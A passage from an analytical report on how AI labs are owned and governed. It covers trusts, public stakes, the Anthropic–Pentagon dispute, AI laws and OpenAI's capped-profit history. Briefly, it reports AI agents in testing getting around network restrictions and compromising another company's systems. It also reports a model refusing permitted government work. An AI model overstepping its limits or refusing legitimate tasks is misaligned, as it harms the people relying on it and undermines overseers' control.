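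Still, the case shows why it matters who later joins an independent board. The first independent directors had served on the company's board before the sale, and Unilever knew whom it was dealing with. Twenty years later, their successors started a conflict that hardly anyone could have foreseen in 2000. A lab that lets its guardians choose their own successors will likewise come to depend on people whom nobody involved in the original arrangement has met.

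### Choosing and removing guardians

Founders can choose the first guardians, but they will tend to pick people who agree with them. Investors have a stronger reason to choose guardians who will not interfere. Eldar and Ørberg therefore want the law to require independence from the company's investors, which they consider more important than independence from founders or donors.

Deciding who should be able to remove guardians is harder, because any group with that power can also use it to intimidate them. Investors in Anthropic can end its trust if a large enough majority agrees, and Fried and Reiter think this makes an outburst like the one at Ben & Jerry's less likely. They doubt that investors would use the power when humanity was really in danger. But investors who think a catastrophe much less likely than the trustees do may vote the trustees out, sincerely believing that their decision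 was unreasonable.

Fixed terms would limit the damage any one guardian could do without giving anyone a new way to pressure them. A single long term would also remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. Letting guardians delay a release while they investigate would give them another serious power besides dismissing the chief executive.

Somebody still has to act when guardians enrich themselves or stop doing the job. In Denmark, a government agency supervises the foundations. In the United States, supervision falls mainly to state attorneys general, most of whom are elected. In 2002 the trust that controls Hershey considered selling the company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later concluded that his intervention had cost shareholders money and kept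 the trust dependent on a single company. Many people in the town of Hershey had feared for their jobs and welcomed the intervention.

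## The case for public bodies, as owners or as regulators

The attorney general who stopped the sale of Hershey answered to the people his decision affected, because they could vote him out. No trustee or shareholder answers to outsiders in that way. The novelist whose books a lab copied, the bookkeeper who lost a job to software and the patient whose records a criminal stole may own no shares in the lab and may never have used its products. As citizens, they can still vote, and each of their votes counts as much as a rich investor's.

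A state can also bind every lab in its territory. *Who Can Say No?* points out that each lab can slow only its own work. A law against a dangerous kind of contract would stop rivals from taking business that a cautious lab refused.

### A cooperative for a territory

Hansmann describes governments as consumer cooperatives for a territory, and he thinks this is clearest in towns. A private company could supply a town's roads and policing for an annual fee. But once people had bought houses there, they would be locked in, and the company could raise the fee. If the company owned all the houses and rented them out, tenants would have little reason to improve them. The simple solution is for residents to own their homes individually and the service supplier jointly, through a town government.

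The argument applies fairly well to AI. People cannot easily leave their country, and if a lab's model makes fraud more common there, they suffer whether or not they use the model. Their government gives them a vote because they live in its territory, so they have a say even if they are not the lab's customers.

But a cooperative looks after its members, and a lab also affects people in other countries. Suppose a precaution would cost an American lab $10 billion and spare people around the world $100 billion of harm, spread evenly among them. About 4 percent of the world's population lives in the United States, so Americans would avoid roughly $4 billion of the harm. If the lab's shareholders were all American, a government that counted only its own citizens would reject the precaution, even though it is worth ten times its cost. Governments sometimes consider foreigners, out of principle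 or because they want something in return, but neither foreigners nor people not yet born can vote them out.

Elections are also a crude way to run a company. A citizen who dislikes how the government handles AI may still vote for it because of its tax policy. And citizens of a large country disagree about far more than a firm's owners usually do.

Only an international body could represent everyone, and the United States once proposed one for atomic energy. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous stage of production, starting with the uranium mines. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. Rivals have accepted inspection more readily than joint ownership. *Who Can Say No?* gives the example of 1987, when the two countries agreed to let each other inspect their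 missile sites. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, but he thought the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

### Public laboratories and nationalisation

A government that wants to control AI can build its own laboratory. The United States has owned the Los Alamos weapons laboratory since 1943 and pays contractors to run it. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained a language model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer and released it with their methods in September 2025. Apertus was far less capable than the leading commercial models.

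A public laboratory at the frontier would be very expensive. In 2025, the European Union planned to put €20 billion into large AI computing centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, compared them to CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments run together. Anthropic alone has committed more than thirty times as much to computing power. A public laboratory might produce safer research, but it would not stop anyone else from releasing a dangerous model.

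Nationalisation would put the private labs under direct public control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of America's nuclear material and the plants that produced it, and private companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would similarly take charge of the most advanced AI within a few years. Taking over the labs has since become very expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offer price, more than the United States spent on defence in 2025.

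### Shares, vetoes and board seats

A minority stake is much cheaper. In August 2025, the US government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money it had already awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so it gained a share of the earnings but almost no control.

The idea soon spread to AI. In June 2026, President Donald Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Under a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", OpenAI would have donated shares, but Anthropic stayed out of it. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, wanted to go further (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). The following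 month, Altman reportedly suggested that all the leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes in major companies for what they call civic dividends. Five percent of Anthropic at its offer price would be worth about $70 billion, or some $200 for each American. That money could help people who lose work to AI, if the fund paid it out to them. But 5 percent of the votes would decide very little at SpaceX, where Musk has more than 80 percent, or at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the board.

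Critics reasonably worry that a government with shares in a lab would hesitate to regulate it, but the government already has a financial interest in the lab's success. It takes 21 percent of an American company's taxable profit, and a 5 percent stake would entitle it to only about another 4 percent. The government collects tax from whichever lab makes the money, but owning shares would give it a reason to favor its own labs, because it would gain when they kept newcomers out.

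Adam Thierer opposes both government control and government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that people have called for political control of every major new technology, always citing aims such as safety or protecting jobs. That history is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but some of those technologies did need controls, such as those on nuclear material.

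A golden share gives a government more power for less money. In June 2025, Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel after giving the American government a single share with vetoes over some company decisions. The government can block the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad or closing certain plants early. Trump exercises these powers himself while he is president, and they then pass to two government departments. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use the share.

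A similar share in a lab could let a government block the release of a model or a sale to a foreign buyer. The veto at US Steel worked because the company had to announce the change at the plant and the workers noticed. It would be much harder for a government to know when to veto a model's release, because most of the evidence of danger is inside the lab.

A public seat on the board would provide some of that information, though one director can easily be outvoted. For decades the president appointed five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company whose shareholders elected the rest. The five did not prevent the company from misstating its profits by billions of dollars, which regulators uncovered in 2004. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, and appointed one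 of the subsidiary's three directors. Many observers saw this as a way to supervise what the company's apps published, a goal that advocates of a public seat may not share.

Officials can also set conditions when a lab needs their approval. California's attorney general obtained oversight when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026).

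### The Pentagon's demand

All these arrangements rely on a government to use its power on behalf of outsiders. A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War offers some evidence on whether it would. The two sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

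American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or switch it off.

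That autumn, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government work. He might instead make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to produce what national defence requires. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military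 contractor could do any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence.

### Opposite rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws. The company had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and it filed both challenges on March 9.

On August 27, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Congress had written the law at issue to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the National Security Agency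 had reportedly begun to use. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the second designation on September 25, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable such models are, while Henderson strongly criticized Hegseth.

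Katsas's concern has some basis. Anthropic could not disable Claude remotely, but a model can refuse a task because of how its developer trained it. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. The department, by contrast, used a special version with fewer restrictions and tested each new model before approving it. Those tests should catch many unwanted refusals, though perhaps not all.

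On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the dispute was still continuing in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

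### Customer, regulator and would-be controller

As a customer, the department had little power over Anthropic, because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, roughly what the company earned every day in the first half of 2026. The department's other powers were a much greater threat. Anthropic estimated that the bans would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, mostly by scaring away defence contractors and other companies. In a single meeting, Hegseth had threatened both to treat the company as too dangerous to buy from and to force it to cooperate because it was so important.

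Hegseth made a serious democratic argument that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Nobody elected Amodei, and an army cannot let each of its suppliers choose its missions. But the dispute also affected people outside it, including the Americans whom the government might watch, and the government was asking for fewer limits on itself. Congress would have been better placed to settle the question, because it can change surveillance law for every supplier and has to debate the change in public.

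Public ownership would probably have made it easier for the department to get its way. A government with a majority of Anthropic's votes could have replaced the board and dropped the two restrictions without declaring the company a risk. Anthropic was able to sue because the government did not control it, so under public ownership there might have been no lawsuit.

One administration's conduct does not show how every government would behave, and two of the three appeals judges thought this conduct lawful. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the fight could not have happened this way in Europe. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules on AI but has no army to equip, so it has less reason to use those rules to win a military contract. Any country that gave a public body a veto over labs could likewise keep that body separate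 from the departments that buy from the labs.

### How rules made insurers and banks safe to own

A government can also protect outsiders by regulating labs that other people own. Hansmann thinks regulation made investor ownership workable in some industries that cooperatives, nonprofits or governments might otherwise dominate. Sweden long had no antitrust law, and shoppers there protected themselves from high prices by forming large consumer cooperatives.

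Life insurance shows how a rule can replace ownership. Policyholder ownership kept investors from stripping early insurers' reserves. In 1858, Massachusetts began requiring insurers to hold enough money to pay future claims, which gave policyholders much the same protection without ownership.

Bank depositors gained similar protection in 1934, when federal insurance began to repay them if a bank failed. Supervisors inspect banks, make them hold capital against losses and can close one before it runs out of money. The system needs all these powers because insured depositors have little reason to worry about where their money goes. In the 1980s, when supervision was weak, the owners of many American savings and loan associations gambled with insured deposits, and the failures cost taxpayers more than $120 billion.

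AI labs will be harder to supervise than insurers. Officials can compare an insurer's reserves with its expected claims because both are sums of money, but nobody can calculate how much testing makes a new model safe enough. A model's dangers may also become clear only after people start to use it.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

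New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's banking and insurance regulator to oversee large developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual audits by independent outsiders, which neither of the other states requires.

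These laws require labs to disclose what they are doing, as earlier rules required for fertiliser, and an auditor may notice when a lab breaks its own promises. But each lab writes its own framework, much like an insurer that chooses its own level of reserves. Such an insurer would be less safe than one that had to meet a level set by the state. The fines are also small for a company like Anthropic, which earned $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

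The EU AI Act comes closer to bank supervision. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3 percent fine on Anthropic would be nearly $1 billion, based on its revenue in early 2026.

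*Who Can Say No?* states that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The Commission's new powers are an important exception, although a model it withdrew could stay on sale elsewhere. The paper proposes a supervisor with authority to stop a lab. Labs would first accept that authority by contract, and a law would later make it binding. The paper notes that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks.

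Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private supervisors instead, because he doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify labs that meet a high standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and labs that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Competing supervisors might find better methods than a single agency, but they might also attract labs by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the savings and loan failures show the danger of protecting owners without supervising them strictly.

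In the worked example with invented figures, fairly modest regulation was enough to make investor control the better choice. Nobody has measured how much harm the real laws prevent. Some of them may also not last, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Harms the laws leave out

California's law addresses catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It counts only incidents that happen in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A patient whose stolen records appear online has been harmed, but far below that threshold. The EU's definition of serious risk is broader and includes harm to fundamental rights, though it also focuses on large-scale effects.

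None of the four laws compensates victims as deposit insurance does. Victims can sue, but they would have to prove that the lab was at fault, and the lab might not have enough money to pay them after a disaster. American law makes the owners of nuclear reactors carry insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, but AI labs have no equivalent duty.

None of these laws protects the bookkeeper, because they do not treat job loss as a danger the lab must prevent. The novelist has slightly more protection in Europe, where developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training material.

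Accidents during testing may also fall outside the rules. According to *Who Can Say No?*, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing between May and July 2026 got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the individual steps. An incident like this can be far less serious than a catastrophe as California defines it. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so a lab could argue that the Act does not apply.

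The EU AI Act also exempts military and national security uses, so even the strongest of these laws would not cover the surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over.

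## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025

No laws covered frontier AI in 2015, and OpenAI's founders tried to protect outsiders through the organisation's design. The founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever, set up a nonprofit laboratory. They expected someone would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and wanted it to benefit everyone. Donors pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from 2023.

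The shortage became pressing in August 2017, when an OpenAI program beat an elite player at a video game. Sutskever testified in 2026 that this success convinced the founders they would "need a big computer" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). They began to discuss for-profit structures. Musk did not object to profit, but he insisted on control and most of the economic interest. Altman testified that the others asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk replied it should perhaps pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman was defending himself against a lawsuit by Musk, which a jury later rejected, so he had reason to tell the story this way. The founders could not agree on a structure, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

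### A company its investors did not control

In March 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while serving its mission.

The new arm was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the proceeds without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The limited partners all signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI later replaced the partnership with a limited liability company, but the nonprofit kept control.

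The nonprofit's directors could add or remove fellow directors by majority vote, and they answered to nobody else. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company. Directors with a stake could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, which included every decision to pay investors or employees. The board also decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which the nonprofit had excluded from its licences to Microsoft.

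In Hansmann's terms, OpenAI had split ownership. The nonprofit had full control, investors and employees had a claim to most of the earnings up to a limit, and the nonprofit had a claim to all earnings above it. Below the limit, the nonprofit had only about 2 percent of the equity in 2023, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned to keep the nonprofit in charge.

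Hansmann's theory suggests that investors who cannot have control will look for protection elsewhere. Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, opposed Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 because OpenAI was a nonprofit, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in 2 years*. Microsoft invested anyway and got by contract much of what it could not get through votes. Over three deals, it gained an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. It also gained the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI and to take part in major decisions affecting how OpenAI's technology reached the market.

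### The cap in numbers

OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times what they put in. If an investor put in I, and the stake earned R before any cap, the investor kept the smaller of two amounts:

min(R, 100 × I)

The nonprofit received the rest. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get $500 million, but if it earned $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing. According to Ground News' *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*, the University of Michigan invested $20 million and has a "target redemption amount" of $2 billion, which is 100 times its investment.

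An investment has to grow by about 58 percent a year to return 100 times its cost in ten years. Very few do, so the cap looked almost meaningless in 2019, but by October 2025, when OpenAI was worth $500 billion, reaching it was no longer a remote possibility. If the first investors had bought in at a valuation of $3 billion (an invented figure) and OpenAI had issued no more equity, they would have reached their cap at $300 billion. Later investors diluted them, so the valuation would have had to be higher.

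OpenAI did not publish the full order in which it would pay people. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a short summary that may not be reliable, puts early investors and employees first and Microsoft after them. The nonprofit came last and would receive the surplus once the others had reached their caps. It might therefore have waited many years for any money, and would have received very little if OpenAI had been only moderately successful.

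### Lower caps that could rise

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to set lower caps for later investors, who would be taking less risk. Fortune (2019) reported that their caps would differ and that Microsoft was not part of the first round. Weiss cites a rumour that returns on Microsoft's 2019 investment were capped at 20 times the amount invested. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post.

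Court documents support these reports. In early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion, about seven times its money, on investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the first $1 billion did have a cap of 20 times, the other $12 billion would have had an average cap of six times. OpenAI has never disclosed the caps, so these figures are only a reconstruction.

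*Non-profit motives* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board with the same provision. According to GeekWire, the increases could roughly double Microsoft's return within four years, from $92 billion to about $191 billion.

This change could have taken most of the surplus away from the nonprofit. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps totaled about $272 billion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion under those caps, the nonprofit would get the remaining $728 billion. If every cap rose by 20 percent a year, four increases would lift the total to about $564 billion and leave the nonprofit about $436 billion. After eight increases, the caps would total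 more than $1 trillion and the nonprofit would get nothing.

A cap on returns never limits what investors receive if OpenAI sets it higher than any return they could plausibly earn, if it keeps rising faster than their investment grows, or if they can persuade the company to remove it before they reach it.

### Whether a cap makes investors more careful

OpenAI wanted the cap to influence behaviour as well as share out money. It hoped that investors and employees would balance commercial success against safety if their gains were limited. Weiss doubts that this worked, partly because many investors in AI companies can profit in other ways. He cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 percent put financial returns ahead of strategic aims.

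Microsoft is his main example. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that it earned money from OpenAI in three ways: payments for cloud computing, a share of profits and the return on its equity. If Microsoft had reached its cap, further profit at OpenAI would have been worth nothing to it as an investor, but it would still have gained whenever OpenAI bought more computing power or Microsoft sold more products built on OpenAI's models. Windows Central reports that Microsoft made $30 billion from OpenAI in two years, more than twice what it had invested, but had costs of about $100 billion, including the investment. These other sources of income had therefore not yet made the partnership profitable, but they gave Microsoft a reason to want rapid growth whatever the cap on its equity.

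The same problem can arise with individuals, because a cap on returns from OpenAI does not limit what someone earns from its suppliers. Weiss notes reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Altman had an interest, including the fusion company Helion.

Weiss also argues that a cap can turn investors against some safety measures. Imagine a startup worth $100 million, with two shareholders who own half each. Its managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million because of the cost. On average the company gains $5 million, so a shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million and supports the feature. But a shareholder with a cap of $50 million has already reached it. She gains nothing if the company's value rises and loses $5 million if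 it falls, so she has a financial reason to oppose the feature.

Weiss's reasoning is correct, but the same cap would also make her oppose a reckless product launch. Suppose the launch has an even chance of raising the company's value to $150 million or cutting it to $60 million. The company again gains $5 million on average.

| Cap on the shareholder's payout | Expected change from the safety feature | Expected change from the hasty release |
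|---|---|---|
| None | +$2.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| $500 million | +$2.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| $50 million | −$2.5 million | −$10 million |
| $5 million | 0 | 0 |

With a cap of $50 million, the shareholder dislikes the release four times as much as the safety feature. A cap discourages every gamble, so whether it protects outsiders depends on which is the bigger gamble, the precaution or the product. For a lab that might release a dangerous model, it will often be the product. The cap of $500 million affects neither decision, and OpenAI's first investors were in roughly that position in 2019.

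The cap also meant that the nonprofit would receive most of its money only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. If OpenAI made just enough to pay investors in full, the nonprofit would get little more than its 2 percent. Directors who wanted to raise as much money as possible for good causes would therefore have had reason to take large risks, like the owners in Hansmann's account who gamble with their lenders' money. Even independent directors, who had no personal stake in the outcome, could have wanted the nonprofit to be rich.

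### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. Toner has testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. At the request of other directors, Sutskever wrote a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Toner said the directors had no single reason but were worried about a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

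Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, later testified under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Altman rejects the accusations of dishonesty.

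On Friday, November 17, four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and none voted against. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman then resigned.

The directors had not warned Microsoft. Nadella recalls in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* that he could not get a clear explanation from them and feared that many employees would leave. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft had a plan within a day to take in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff. Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or starting a rival company. Other investors considered writing down their stakes to zero.

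Murati tried to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft, and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report on Murati's recollections that draws on Bloomberg. Sutskever also signed the letter, and testified that he changed his mind because he feared the crisis would destroy OpenAI. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

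Altman returned five days after his dismissal, with a new board. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft had no right to choose directors, but jurors in 2026 saw messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed candidates. Nadella acknowledged opposing Diane Greene, a former Google executive, because of her connection with a Microsoft rival (Republic World's *'Amateur City'*). Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

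### Why the dismissal failed

The directors had all the legal power they needed, though some people conclude that they were too weak. They gave in because of what other people could do to the company. Weiss describes this as the usual example of how the people a startup depends on can make its formal controls almost meaningless.

Others blame the directors for using their power badly, and Fried and Reiter count the dismissal among their cases of guardians who defeated their own aims. The evidence for this has become stronger. Testimony in 2026 gave employees and investors far more reason to doubt Altman than the board's short announcement had. If the directors had published some of that information at the time, fewer people might have signed the letter. According to *The Adult in the Room*, a blog post by ppb1701, Sutskever later described the board as rushed and inexperienced.

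Murati's position was especially important. She shared some of the directors' concerns about Altman, but she thought dismissing him would break up the company. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own choice would determine the outcome. If the directors had secured Murati's public support before they acted, they might have kept many of the staff. They had a reason for secrecy, since consulting widely would have given Altman time to organise his supporters. But that does not explain why they had no convincing case to offer after they dismissed him.

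A third explanation is that the structure did not account for employees' ability to leave. Microsoft could have hired them all at once, and they could have continued much of the same work there because it had the computers, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said at the time, "we are below them, above them and around them". He testified that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed.

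The directors therefore had to compare Altman's return with the likely alternative, that he and most of the staff would build the same models at a company with no nonprofit in charge. Even a director who cared only about the mission could have preferred to take him back.

The cap did not help the directors. It limited what investors and employees could gain, but they could still lose their entire stakes if OpenAI collapsed. The cap was also high enough to attract them, which gave them large potential gains to protect.

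OpenAI's structure probably mattered more than the directors' mistakes, because even a well-prepared board would have faced Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees. But the mistakes gave employees a reason to accept it. The nonprofit might have reduced this risk when it negotiated with Microsoft, for example by insisting that Microsoft would lose its licence if it hired OpenAI's staff in bulk, though Microsoft might not have invested $13 billion on those terms.

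### Why investors wanted the cap gone

The new directors kept the 2019 structure at first. In September 2024, news emerged of a plan to end the nonprofit's control and give Altman equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The following month, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that OpenAI change its structure and remove the profit cap within two years. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that investors in two funding rounds could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if the directors did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines.

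In December 2024, OpenAI published its plan to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run and control the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, a restriction the founders had intended.

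Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9 to 19 percent of the company. In return, the nonprofit would have given up control of OpenAI and its right to all profits above the caps.

Investors had a financial reason to dislike the cap, because they expect most startups to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses. Suppose an investment has a one in ten chance of returning 30 times its cost and otherwise returns nothing, so that its average return is three times its cost. If returns are capped at seven times the investment, the average falls to 0.7 times its cost, and an investor would expect to lose money. OpenAI was also competing for capital with labs that offered uncapped shares.

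OpenAI gave a different reason in May 2025, which Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes. It said that the capped structure had made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. If competition keeps profits modest, however, investors will never reach their caps, so keeping the caps would cost them nothing. The investors' insistence on removing the caps suggests that they thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily profitable, and that the nonprofit was giving up something valuable.

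Ordinary shares would still have been easier to value and to sell to the public than claims with separately negotiated limits. OpenAI could have used them and kept the nonprofit's claim to very large profits, for example by giving the nonprofit a large block of extra shares once the company passed a certain value.

By then OpenAI had dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, after public criticism and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It still removed the caps. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati report that OpenAI believed the revised plan would still satisfy its commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank.

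## Public benefit corporations: OpenAI since 2025, and xAI

In October 2025, OpenAI removed its profit caps and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic is also a PBC, and Elon Musk's xAI had a similar legal form for a little over a year. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, created the PBC form in 2013.

### What Delaware law requires

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the document that sets up the company. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. For an AI lab, the people affected could include outsiders such as a bookkeeper or a hospital patient.

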